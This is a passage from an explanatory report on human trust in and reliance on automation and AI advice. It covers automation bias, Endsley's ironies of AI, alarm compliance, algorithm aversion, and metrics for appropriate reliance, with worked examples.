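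Experience partly protected the radiologists, but in Kathleen Mosier's research, more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

### Attention as the common cause

In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that both come from how people distribute attention. Someone with several tasks shifts attention away from the automated one. This does no harm while the machine works, but the longer it runs without a problem, the less the person looks at it. After noticing a failure, the person watches it more closely for a while.

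On this account, complacency and omission errors come from looking at the raw information too rarely. Commission errors can also happen this way, or when a person looks at the contradicting evidence but gives it too little weight. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as novices, and concluded that neither practice nor instructions reliably prevent them.

This account fits the 1993 result, in which people noticed failures very well when they had nothing else to do. It may also explain why a second crew member did not help Skitka's students, since the co-pilots had a competing task too: the experimenters had given them 75 multiplication problems. Eye-tracking provides more direct evidence. In one study, some air traffic controllers missed a conflict between aircraft that their aid had not flagged, and they had looked at the radar less than the controllers who caught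 it.

The account is weaker for people who look straight at the right gauge and still follow the aid. Parasuraman and Manzey have to say that these people looked at the gauge without paying attention to it. That may be true, but it is much harder to check than where someone looked.

Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, argued that missing a machine's failure doesn't prove complacency. If a machine fails once a year, it makes sense to check it only occasionally, and anyone who checks occasionally will miss some failures. To prove complacency, a researcher has to work out how often an ideal observer would have looked, and then show that the person looked less often. Most experiments count missed failures instead.

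### Labels or explanations?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) make a broader objection in *Human factors and folk models*. Their main example of a "folk model", an everyday notion that passes for a scientific explanation, is complacency. If an investigator says that a crew missed a fault because they were complacent, but the only evidence of complacency is that they missed the fault, the investigator has only renamed the event.

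Dekker and Hollnagel add that no observation could prove such an explanation wrong, and that people stretch it to cover situations it was never meant for. They want researchers to describe how people perform and spend less time inferring uncertain states of mind.

In a 2008 reply, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust. They pointed to many experiments that measure these through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own ratings. They also argued that the three are distinct from performance. For example, a driver may understand a traffic situation perfectly and still brake too late, or be oblivious to it and still avoid a crash.

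In a common method of measuring situation awareness, the experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks participants what was happening. Participants can answer wrongly before anything has gone wrong in the task. This is a good answer to the charge that the concept is circular, because it shows that low awareness is more than another name for a bad outcome.

Measures of awareness don't always agree, though. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* cites Endsley's own analysis of 37 studies, which found very little correlation between how aware people think they are and how aware they turn out to be. Asking people to rate their awareness therefore measures something different from testing it, and the argument over the nuclear crews was partly about this difference.

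"Complacency" is harder to defend, but the 1993 experiment's finding can be stated without the word. People who had other tasks missed more of a machine's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. This prediction was testable, and it did not hold when monitoring was the only task. Stated this way, the result describes performance, which is what Dekker and Hollnagel ask for. Calling a crew complacent after an accident explains nothing unless the investigator knows how often the crew checked the machine and how often they should have.

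Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, have since extended the criticism to the whole field, accusing it of treating people as unreliable machine parts. They think that variability in human behaviour keeps systems running, because people handle situations that designers did not foresee. One of their examples is the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which software pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had never told pilots or airlines that the software existed. Calling this a monitoring failure would blame people who could not have known what to monitor. The point is fair, but it doesn't cover Skitka's students, who knew that the monitor existed and could be wrong, but followed it anyway.

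### Endsley's five ironies of AI

Forty years after Bainbridge, Endsley argued that most of Bainbridge's argument applies to AI, because people still have to watch the system and correct it. Endsley had earlier proposed an "automation conundrum": the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its operators are to know what is going on and be able to take over. Her paper *Ironies of artificial intelligence* adds five ironies specific to AI.

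The first irony is that AI is still not very intelligent, so people can't leave it unsupervised. Endsley wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT could only rephrase information from its database and predict the next word, and she said in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes* in 2024 that AI only recognises statistical patterns. These statements no longer describe AI's abilities well in late 2026, but the case for monitoring requires only that AI sometimes makes serious mistakes, which it still does.

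Endsley's second irony is that the more intelligent and adaptive an AI system is, the less people can understand it. The plant operators Bainbridge described could learn the rules that their computer followed. A system that learned from examples has no such rules to read. Even its developers may not know which features of a situation it responds to, and it may keep changing.

The third is that more capable AI makes people worse at compensating for its weaknesses. People who know they have lost track of a situation tend to slow down and gather information, but with a capable system they may not realise they have lost track. Endsley here extends Bainbridge's concern that operators would lack information. In a survey of Tesla drivers that Endsley cites, 46% believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, and 45% reported that they had become more complacent. Both reports could be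 accurate, since a driver who is free to look around may notice more at some moments and much less at others.

The fourth irony is that more intelligent AI is also harder to understand, so people are less able to find its limits and biases and to decide when to use it. Endsley adds that an AI recommendation affects the judgement of the person who is supposed to check it. People start from the recommendation and then look for evidence for or against it, which tends to favour the recommendation. Bainbridge doubted that the operator's judgement was good enough but did not consider that the machine might change it. The mammography results fit this effect.

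The fifth irony is that the more naturally an AI system communicates, the harder it is to tell how far to trust it. People usually judge information by its source, its age and whether it conflicts with other information. A chatbot can blend many sources into one confident-sounding answer that hides all three. Endsley cites a 2023 test in which ChatGPT produced false stories on 80 of 100 topics known for misinformation. The figure is too old to describe current chatbots, but more accurate answers would still lack the information people use to judge them.

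All of these ironies except the first predict that monitoring gets harder as AI gets better. Endsley supports this mostly with studies of older automation and with reasoning about how AI differs from it. A direct test would compare people monitoring a weaker and a stronger AI system on the same task, but few of the studies she cites do this.

People who use language models also monitor differently from an operator at a quiet control panel. *Ironies of Generative AI*, a review that applies human factors research to these systems, describes how users shift from producing work to evaluating it. It lists this shift among the reasons some people become less productive with AI, along with automation's tendency to make easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder, which Bainbridge also described. Mackworth's dial is a poor model of reading an AI's draft, because the reader may need to judge every sentence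 rather than wait for a rare signal. Bainbridge's other difficulty fits better, because the reader often can't retrace how the AI reached its answer and can only decide whether the answer looks acceptable.

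## Trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour

People who can't check every answer a machine gives still have to decide how much to rely on it. In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See argue that trust guides this decision when the machine is too complex to understand fully.

### From belief to behaviour

So far, this report has defined trust as an attitude that an aid will help a person reach their goals under uncertainty. The definition comes from Lee and See, who add that the person must be vulnerable, meaning they have something to lose if the aid fails. They apply it to trust in people as well as machines.

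Earlier writers had used "trust" for an expectation, for a willingness to take a risk, and for the act of taking it. To keep these apart, Lee and See borrowed a chain of four steps from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. For a driver with a navigation app, it might run like this:

1. *Belief*: the app has steered the driver round most of the recent traffic jams.
2. *Attitude*: the driver trusts the app.
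3. *Intention*: the driver plans to follow its route to the airport.
4. *Behaviour*: the driver follows it.

Trust is the second step and reliance is the fourth, so factors other than trust also affect reliance. Workload, perceived risk, self-confidence and the effort of switching the aid on all affect the intention. Lack of time or a wrong setting can then stop the person from acting on it. The driver may trust the app completely and still leave without it because typing in the address would take longer than the detour.

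People also rely on aids they don't trust, like the radiologist with a long queue of scans. Others are obliged to, such as an insurance clerk who may accept every recommendation the software makes because the employer wants a written justification for each departure. A researcher who used this behaviour to measure trust would misread the clerk, and a manager who explained the software's limits would probably not change the clerk's behaviour.

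Attitude questionnaires can be a misleading guide to how people behave with automation. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacent attitudes towards automation caught 53.4% of a machine's failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%, the opposite of what one would expect. Lee and See suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

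The beliefs behind trust can concern a machine's performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works) or its purpose (why someone built it). Trust tends to be stable when it rests on several of these kinds of belief and is fragile when it rests on only one. New users have not yet seen the machine perform, so their trust often comes from its stated purpose. In one study, operators who had read what the automation was for began with a high level of trust based on purpose.

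### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three terms to describe how well trust fits a machine's abilities.

*Calibration* is how closely a person's trust in a system matches the system's ability. If a navigation app predicts the arrival time correctly six times out of ten, a driver who expects nine correct predictions trusts it too much, and one who expects three trusts it too little.

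*Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of ability. Suppose a dispatcher uses three route planners that are right 95%, 75% and 50% of the time, but expects 78%, 74% and 70%. The dispatcher ranks the planners correctly, and the average expectation is nearly right. But the dispatcher expects a gap of only 8 points between the best and worst planners, when the real gap is 45, and so will follow the worst too often and waste time checking the best.

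*Specificity* is how much a person's trust varies between parts of a machine or from moment to moment. With high functional specificity, a driver trusts a car to stay in its lane on a motorway but not to park itself. With high temporal specificity, the same driver trusts the lane-keeping less in fog. A driver whose trust has low specificity trusts every part of the car equally in all weather.

An average trust rating can therefore look healthy while hiding serious mistakes about particular functions or conditions.

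### The orange juice plant

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment from the early 1990s in which John Lee and Neville Moray had volunteers run a simulated plant for pasteurising orange juice. Participants worked for two hours a day over three days. They could run each of three subsystems by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, and switch at any time. One subsystem failed from time to time under both manual and automatic control. After each session participants rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in doing the job manually.

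Operators tend to use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves, and to work by hand when it doesn't. So if two operators both rate their trust in a controller at 6 out of 10, but one rates their own skill at 8 and the other at 4, the first may work by hand while the second uses the controller. Training can therefore change how much someone relies on a machine without changing their opinion of it.

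Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports four experiments with this plant. In the second, a time-series model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias towards manual or automatic control accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the three controllers. A third experiment replicated the result with different faults.

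Those high percentages are not due to trust and self-confidence alone. Dzindolet and colleagues point out that participants rarely changed their allocation during a session, even after a failure, so a model that includes their standing preferences will predict their behaviour well. The comparison between trust and self-confidence probably explains which mode a person settles into better than it explains what the person does minute by minute.

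In Lee's first experiment, a fault affected trust over several trials. Lee and See describe the effect as an exponential curve, in which the largest change comes immediately and later changes get smaller. Trust falls and then recovers after a temporary fault, but if the fault persists, trust keeps falling until operators understand the problem and learn to work around it. A fault's predictability matters as much as its size. A small fault with erratic results damaged trust more than a large, constant one, because operators could correct for the constant error.

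In the fourth experiment, operators looked more often at automation they didn't trust. Trust therefore affects how closely people watch a machine as well as whether they switch it on.

Trust also depends on past reliance, because operators who don't use a controller can't see it working well. This may be why trust fails to recover fully when a machine improves. Lee and See think this feedback loop could explain why people differ so much in their trust. A small difference in trust can determine whether someone tries the automation, and only people who try it can see it work and come to trust it more.

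Self-confidence can be as badly calibrated as trust. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See cite, the experimenters modelled an automatic system on participants' own behaviour, so it performed exactly as well as they did, but participants were still more confident in themselves than in the system. In another experiment, errors by a car navigation aid reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew than in one they didn't.

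### Alarms and silence

An alarm system gives people information even when it is silent, because silence means that nothing is wrong. Joachim Meyer proposed in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) that people may trust the alarm and the silence separately. Meyer called acting on an alarm "compliance" and doing nothing while it is silent "reliance", a narrower sense of that word than usual.

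False alarms should mainly make operators less ready to respond when the alarm sounds. An operator who has rushed to check nine false alarms will respond more slowly to the tenth alarm. Missed events should mainly make operators less willing to assume that all is well when the alarm is silent, because an operator who has found faults that the alarm did not report will start watching the instruments again.

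When danger is rare, as in the earlier alarm example, most alarms can be false while silence remains trustworthy. Suppose that something dangerous is happening on 1% of occasions, and that the alarm detects 95% of real events and goes off wrongly on 5% of normal occasions. In 10,000 occasions:

| | Real event (100) | Nothing wrong (9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm sounds** | 95 | 495 |
| **Alarm stays silent** | 5 | 9,405 |

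The chance that an alarm is real is then

$$P(\text{event} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.16$$

so about five alarms in six are false, although the system gives the right output 95% of the time. Better detection would hardly help. If the alarm caught every event, the share of real alarms would rise only to 17%. Reducing the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 49%.

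When the same system gives no alarm, it is correct 99.95% of the time. An operator who doubts its alarms but relaxes when it is quiet understands it rather well. But whether it is sensible to ignore an alarm depends on how much effort a check takes and how bad a missed event would be.

Designers usually set alarms to go off easily, because they regard a miss as worse than a false alarm. Wickens and Colcombe tested this choice in two experiments in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007). Student pilots kept a cursor on target with a joystick while a display warned them of aircraft on a collision course. The basic two-state alert was right about 75% of the time in both experiments, with 10 misses and 10 false alarms per 80 events in the first, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in the second.

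With more false alarms, the pilots complied less with the alerts but steered better and judged conflicts more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that some extra false alarms are worth having. But more than half of the aircraft in these sessions were on a collision course, so most alerts were still real. When real events are as rare as in the table above, an alarm that goes off more easily adds mostly false alarms.

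Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined 22 studies in which people used an imperfect alarm while doing another task. When the share of alarms that were real was ten percentage points higher, people were about seven points more likely to act on an alarm without checking. When the share of silences that were correct was ten points higher, they were about nine points more likely to accept silence without checking. The two increases did not differ significantly.

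People may still be more sensitive to misses than to false alarms when a system is highly reliable. Schuler describes an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which how often people responded to alarms without checking them fell by roughly 25% when the share of real alarms dropped from 90% to 70%. How often they accepted silence without checking fell by as much when the share of correct silences dropped only from 98% to 93%.

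The two kinds of trust aren't always separate. Some experiments found that false alarms reduce only people's trust in the alarms, while misses reduce only their trust that all is well when no alarm sounds. Others found that false alarms reduce both kinds of trust. One proposed reason is that people notice a false alarm at once but may not notice a miss.

People don't always respond to alarms in proportion to how often the alarms are right. Schuler describes a 1995 experiment in which just under 10% of participants followed every alarm from a system that was right 75% of the time or ignored every alarm from one that was right 25% of the time. Other people match probabilities, acting on about 70% of the alarms from a system whose alarms are real 70% of the time. If they have no other information, matching gives the right response only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while following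 every alarm gives it 70% of the time.

### When an aid is worse than none

In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined the results of earlier experiments to estimate how reliable a diagnostic aid (one that judges whether something is wrong) must be before it helps. They put the break-even point at about 70%. Below that, people on average did worse with the aid than without it.

A bad aid can do harm because, as Wickens and Colcombe note, people may keep depending on it after its reliability has fallen below a threshold, which they put at around 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it.

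A later experiment provides limited support for the estimate. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two better aids improved their ability to tell signals from noise, and the 60% aid did not. According to Schuler, participants used the poorer aid more efficiently than the better ones, so they gained less from the better aids relative to what was possible. Bartlett and McCarley attributed this to a preference for disusing imperfect aids.

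Schuler's own analysis found that people switched from following an aid to checking it when about 70% of its alarms, or 60% of its silences, were correct. Because this is similar to Wickens and Dixon's figure, Schuler suggests that people check at sensible times. That reading is generous, since the data on checking came from only three papers for alarms and two for silences, and the share of alarms that are correct is a different measure from an aid's overall reliability.

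The 70% figure is a useful warning against deploying poor aids, but it doesn't work as a pass mark. Someone who is right 55% of the time without help can benefit from an aid that would only distract someone who is right 90% of the time. The figure also means little when events are rare, because a broken alarm that never sounds is right 99% of the time if danger is present 1% of the time.

### The camouflaged soldier

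Mary Dzindolet's group studied how seeing an aid make mistakes affects people's trust in it. In their task, described in *A Framework of Automation Use*, students looked at about 200 photographs of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, each for three-quarters of a second. About half showed a soldier in camouflage. The aid, a "contrast detector", also classified each photograph as containing a soldier or not.

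In one experiment, the students saw the detector's answer before giving their own. They made errors on 27% of the slides that the detector got wrong and 13% of those it got right, so they were more prone to follow bad advice than to reject good advice. This held whether the detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time.

In other experiments, the students saw the detector's answer only after giving their own. At the end, they had to choose whether their own answers or the detector's would count on ten randomly chosen slides, with each correct answer earning them 50 cents in cafeteria coupons. Of the students who had learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers. Nearly a quarter of participants explained that they trusted the detector less than themselves.

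Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the reversal to timing, since people who see the advice first can use it instead of examining the slide themselves. They call the evidence for this indirect, and the experiments also asked participants to do different things. Accepting help with one slide is a smaller commitment than letting the aid decide all ten, especially with money at stake.

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three further studies with the same task, which tested whether an explanation could prevent the loss of trust. Students initially considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the experimenters had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted.

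This result suggests that being open about a machine's faults doesn't necessarily produce the right amount of trust. Knowing why a machine makes errors can make them seem understandable and limited, but it doesn't tell people how many to expect. In Lee and See's terms, the explanation gave students information about process, which they used to judge performance.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

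Psychologists who study forecasting later found the same contradiction. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it err "algorithm aversion". In their experiments, only some participants watched a statistical model make forecasts, such as how well business students would do. All participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it forecast more accurately than the person.

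In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported "algorithm appreciation". Participants in their judge-advisor experiments estimated quantities such as the weight of a person in a photograph, and relied more on advice they believed came from an algorithm than on advice they believed came from people.

The two results are compatible because the experiments put different questions to people in different positions.

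The best-supported difference between the studies is whether participants had seen errors. Logg's participants mostly had no record of the algorithm's mistakes. Dietvorst's team randomly chose which participants saw the record, so the experiment gives good evidence that seeing the errors caused the change. Dzindolet's students began with trust and lost it when they saw mistakes.

The kind of decision also matters. Someone revising an estimate can move part of the way towards the advice, but staking a bonus on one forecaster is all or nothing, as is the choice over cafeteria coupons.

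How much people rely on an algorithm also depends on the alternative, as the orange juice experiments suggest. Logg's group found that algorithm appreciation weakened when the alternative was the person's own estimate rather than someone else's. Professionals who made forecasts regularly were more confident in their own judgement, so they gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

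People tend to accept advice from an algorithm they haven't seen fail, particularly when they are unsure of themselves, and to abandon one too readily after watching it make mistakes. They don't seem to have a general preference for or against machines that a designer could plan around. Even with the same aid, what people say they prefer can differ from what they do. Lee and See mention a 2002 study in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones, but were more likely to neglect the automated ones.

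### Trust in ChatGPT

Trust is more complicated with language models because one product does many jobs, some much better than others. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, 77 of them in computer science, and interviewed four. Students rated their trust from 1 to 5.

Students who used ChatGPT more than once a week gave it an average trust rating of 3.43, compared with 2.85 among those who used it less. Students who said they understood how language models work trusted it less than the others did (3.06 against 3.35), though the difference was only just statistically significant. Field of study made no significant difference. The link between trust and use fits Lee and See's loop, in which each leads to the other, but a single survey can't show which came first.

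Students' trust in ChatGPT varied by task, which Lee and See call functional specificity. They trusted it most for coding and summarising, and least for entertainment and producing citations. One postgraduate at first trusted it to gather information, then looked up its references and found that some did not exist. The student still used it for simple jobs such as correcting grammar.

Yet confidence in ChatGPT's references was also the strongest correlate of overall trust in it. Bouyzourn and Birch take this as a sign of automation bias, because the tool was known to get references wrong. The survey can't establish that, because automation bias is a behaviour and the survey recorded only what students thought, so a student who rated the references highly may still check every one.

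Bouyzourn and Birch define trust as "calibrated reliance", which combines an attitude with a behaviour and assumes that both already match how reliable the machine is. Their questionnaire measured only the students' attitude. To find out whether these students rely on ChatGPT too much, a researcher would have to give them answers of known quality and record which ones they used.

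## Appropriate reliance and how to measure it

Researchers need a standard for how much people should rely on an aid before they can say that people rely on it too much. The usual standard, called appropriate reliance, is that people should follow the aid when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. The obvious ways of measuring this are misleading, and the standard may be unfair to people who can't know in advance when the aid will be wrong.

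### One hundred hotel reviews

Suppose a person judges whether each of 100 hotel reviews is genuine or fake. For each review, the person answers alone, sees an AI's answer, and then gives a final answer.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right at first** | 55 | 10 |
| **Person wrong at first** | 25 | 10 |

Out of 100 cases, the person alone gets 65 right and the AI alone gets 80. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would get 90, because both give the same wrong answer in the other 10.

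The person and the AI disagree on 35 reviews. Of the 25 that only the AI gets right, the person adopts the AI's answer on 15. Of the 10 that only the person gets right, the person keeps the right answer on 6. If the person never changes an answer that the AI agrees with, the final score is 55 + 15 + 6 = 76.

The simplest measure of reliance is agreement, the share of final answers that match the AI's. Here it is 84%, but in 65 of those 84 cases the person had given the same answer before seeing the AI's, so agreement overstates reliance.

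The switching rate excludes these coincidences by counting only how often people change their answer to the AI's when the two differ. This person switches in 19 of 35 such cases, or 54%. But the rate doesn't distinguish good switches from bad ones. Nineteen well-chosen switches would have given a final score of 84, and 19 badly chosen ones a score of 64, which is worse than working alone.

Good choices raise final accuracy, but people with very different habits can reach the same score of 76. One person might follow the AI on 21 of the 25 reviews that only it gets right, and on all 10 where it is wrong. Another might follow it on only 11 of the 25 but never follow it when it is wrong. The first should doubt the AI more, and the second should doubt it less. Accuracy also rises when the AI improves, even if its user judges advice no better than before.

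Many researchers therefore report two figures, one for cases where the AI is right and one for cases where it is wrong. In the example, the person rejects 10 correct AI answers and accepts 14 wrong ones. That looks mainly like over-reliance, yet the person would have scored higher by following the AI every time. This contradiction arises because the person had already made 10 of the 14 "over-reliance" errors unaided. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out the same contradiction in published experiments.

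### Relying on the AI and relying on oneself

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by counting only the cases in which one party is right and the other wrong. They calculate two ratios, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\sum_i \text{CAIR}_i}{\sum_i \text{CA}_i} = \frac{15}{25} = 0.6 \qquad\qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_i \text{CSR}_i}{\sum_i \text{IA}_i} = \frac{6}{10} = 0.6$$

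In each case, CA is 1 if the person is wrong at first and the AI is right, and CAIR is 1 if the person then adopts the AI's answer. IA is 1 if the person is right at first and the AI is wrong, and CSR is 1 if the person then keeps the right answer. Otherwise, each term is 0.

In the example, the final score is 55 + 25 × RAIR + 10 × RSR, so the result of any habit is easy to work out:

| What the person does when the two disagree | RAIR | RSR | Final score |
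|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the AI | 0 | 1 | 65 |
| Behaves as in the example | 0.6 | 0.6 | 76 |
| Always follows the AI | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| Always picks the right answer | 1 | 1 | 90 |

Always following the AI scores four points higher than the more balanced approach, because the AI is right in 25 of the 35 disagreements. A person whose two ratios were equal would need more than 0.71 on each to beat the AI. A person with a relative AI reliance of 0.6 would only match the AI, even if its wrong advice never misled them.

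Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when the results beat both the person alone and the AI alone, which is complementarity. Neither the person in the example nor the one who always follows the AI qualifies. This use of the word is strange, because if the AI were right wherever the person was, nobody could beat it, so nobody could rely on it appropriately. Schemmer and colleagues accept that when an AI's errors are random, people should follow whichever is better on average, themselves or the AI, and intend their definition for errors with a pattern that people can learn to spot.

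A high ratio alone is also weak evidence of skill. Someone who switched at random in 30% of disagreements would on average have a relative AI reliance of 0.3 and a relative self-reliance of 0.7. Random switching gives two ratios that add up to about 1, whatever the switching rate, so only a sum above 1 shows an ability to tell good advice from bad.

In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, 200 people judged hotel reviews with an AI's help. Those who saw only the AI's answers had ratios of 29.6% and 71.9%. Schemmer and colleagues took the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the two ratios add up to 1.01, almost exactly what random switching would give. Those who also saw which words had influenced the AI had ratios of 38.9% and 69.5%, which add up to a slightly better 1.08. Each participant judged only 16 reviews, so each ratio for a given person is based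 on about four cases.

Reporting both ratios reveals trade-offs that a single score would hide. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance, compared with explanations based on features. People followed more of the AI's advice, both good and bad.

The ratios can leave out cases when a question has more than two possible answers. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applies them to lay people deciding whether a patient has a cold, influenza or dengue. If the person's answer is a cold, the AI's is influenza and the correct one is dengue, neither ratio includes the case.

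Both ratios also require people to answer before they see the AI's answer, which they seldom have to do at work. Committing to an answer first could change how they treat the advice. Guo and colleagues describe an experiment on predicting re-arrest in which Riccardo Fogliato's team compared asking for a person's answer first with showing the AI's first, and found no clear difference in accuracy.

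### The wrong amount of reliance or the wrong cases

A person can lose points by following the AI too often or too seldom, or by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues separate these losses by comparing the person with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the same information. In the hotel example, this takes four scores:

- The *baseline* is the better of the two parties working alone, which is the AI's 80.
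- The *benchmark* is the best score that a rational decision-maker could get by choosing between the two answers in each case. Here it is at most 90.
- The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the best score possible for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the person did. With 19 switches, all in the right places, it is 84.
- The *actual score* is 76.

The gap of 10 between baseline and benchmark is the most that combining the two could add, and Guo and colleagues use it as their unit:

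$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{90-84}{10} = 0.6 \qquad\qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{84-76}{10} = 0.8$$

The person loses six points by following the AI too rarely and eight by choosing the wrong cases in which to follow it. Ideally, they would follow it in 25 of the 35 disagreements, or 71%. They follow it in only 54%, so they under-rely on it, which removes the earlier contradiction.

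Someone who always follows the AI has a reliance loss of 1 and a discrimination loss of 0. The discrimination loss is 0 because accepting every answer leaves no choice about which ones to accept, so it doesn't show that the person judges advice well.

The benchmark of 90 assumes that the reviews contain enough clues to settle every disagreement. If they contained none, it would be best to always follow the AI, and the benchmark would fall to 80. Researchers seldom know how much people could learn from the available information, so Guo and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower limit. Some of what they call discrimination loss may be unavoidable.

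Still, the method can change what researchers conclude from an experiment. Gagan Bansal's team gave people an AI's help with questions from a law school admission test and found that explanations did not improve their results. The team suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their results very little. Following it on the wrong questions lowered their results far more, so advice to trust the AI less would have addressed the smaller problem.

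Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found the opposite tendency in a larger body of data, which combined 10 datasets with over 41,000 judgements on matters such as skin cancer, faked videos and re-arrest. People adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it disagreed with them and was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it disagreed and was wrong.

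The AI was right in about 21 of every 34 of these disagreements. At those rates, people ended up with the right answer in 17 or 18 of the 34, fewer than if they had always accepted the AI's answer.

Berger and colleagues separate judgement from willingness with signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing how people pick out signals from noise. If $H$ is the share of correct opposing advice that people accept and $F$ is the share of wrong opposing advice that they accept, then

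$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A higher $d'$ means that people are better at telling good advice from bad, and a positive $c$ means that they lean towards rejecting advice of either kind.

The person in the hotel example has a $d'$ of 0.51 and a $c$ of 0. The averages from the 10 datasets give a $d'$ of about 0.43 and a $c$ of about 0.63, so the people in them were nearly as good at judging advice but much more reluctant to take it. A $c$ of 0 isn't ideal either when the AI is right in most disagreements, because people should then lean towards accepting its answers.

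A design can raise a reliance score without improving anyone's judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the experiment gave no evidence that they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

### When a reliable AI happens to be wrong

Suppose a person who is right 60% of the time at a task gets help from an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure about a case and follows the AI, which is wrong this time. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses this example to ask whether following the AI was inappropriate.

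On the outcome view, a person who accepts a wrong answer from an AI has relied on it too much. On the policy view, which Fok and Weld prefer, people rely appropriately if they follow their own judgment or the AI's answer, whichever is more likely to be right given what they know. By that standard, a person who had good reason to think the AI was more likely to be right was correct to follow it, even though its answer was wrong.

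Fok and Weld's best argument concerns two loan applicants with identical records. The AI predicts that neither will default, but one does. Under the outcome view, a loan officer should accept the prediction for one applicant and reject it for the other, which no training could teach because nothing distinguishes the two applicants.

The outcome view requires only the correct answers, but the policy view also requires deciding what the person should take into account. Fok and Weld list the AI's past record, the details of the case, the particular recommendation and any explanation. These can conflict. In Skitka's flight simulator experiment, the automatic monitor's record gave students good reason to follow it, but a glance at the gauges would have shown them when an instruction was wrong. Under the policy view, those students over-relied only if we count what they could easily have found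 out, and somebody must then decide how much checking to expect.

Outcome measures are reasonable for comparing two designs over many cases, because good and bad luck largely cancel out, but they are a poor way to judge one radiologist after one missed cancer. Guo and colleagues' benchmark is closer to the policy view, since it is based on what a rational person could have done with the information available.

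Good reliance also doesn't guarantee good results. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, sorting images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both can always tell when the AI is right and use its answer then; otherwise they answer for themselves. With the AI, Avery's accuracy rises from 80% to 82% and Blake's from 50% to 55%. Their reliance is equally good, but an employer would care more about the 27-point gap between them. Fok and Weld think researchers should concentrate on overall performance.

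### Three views in 22 studies

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three views of how to measure appropriate reliance. Ten experiments used the traditional view and tested whether people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' ratios, which Raees and Papangelis call the appropriateness view. Two used the dominance view, developed by Federico Cabitza's team, and measured whether the AI's influence makes decisions better or worse.

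The three views label the same behaviour differently. This table applies the review's labels to the 100 hotel reviews:

| First answer | AI | Final answer | Cases | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
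| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 10 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 15 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
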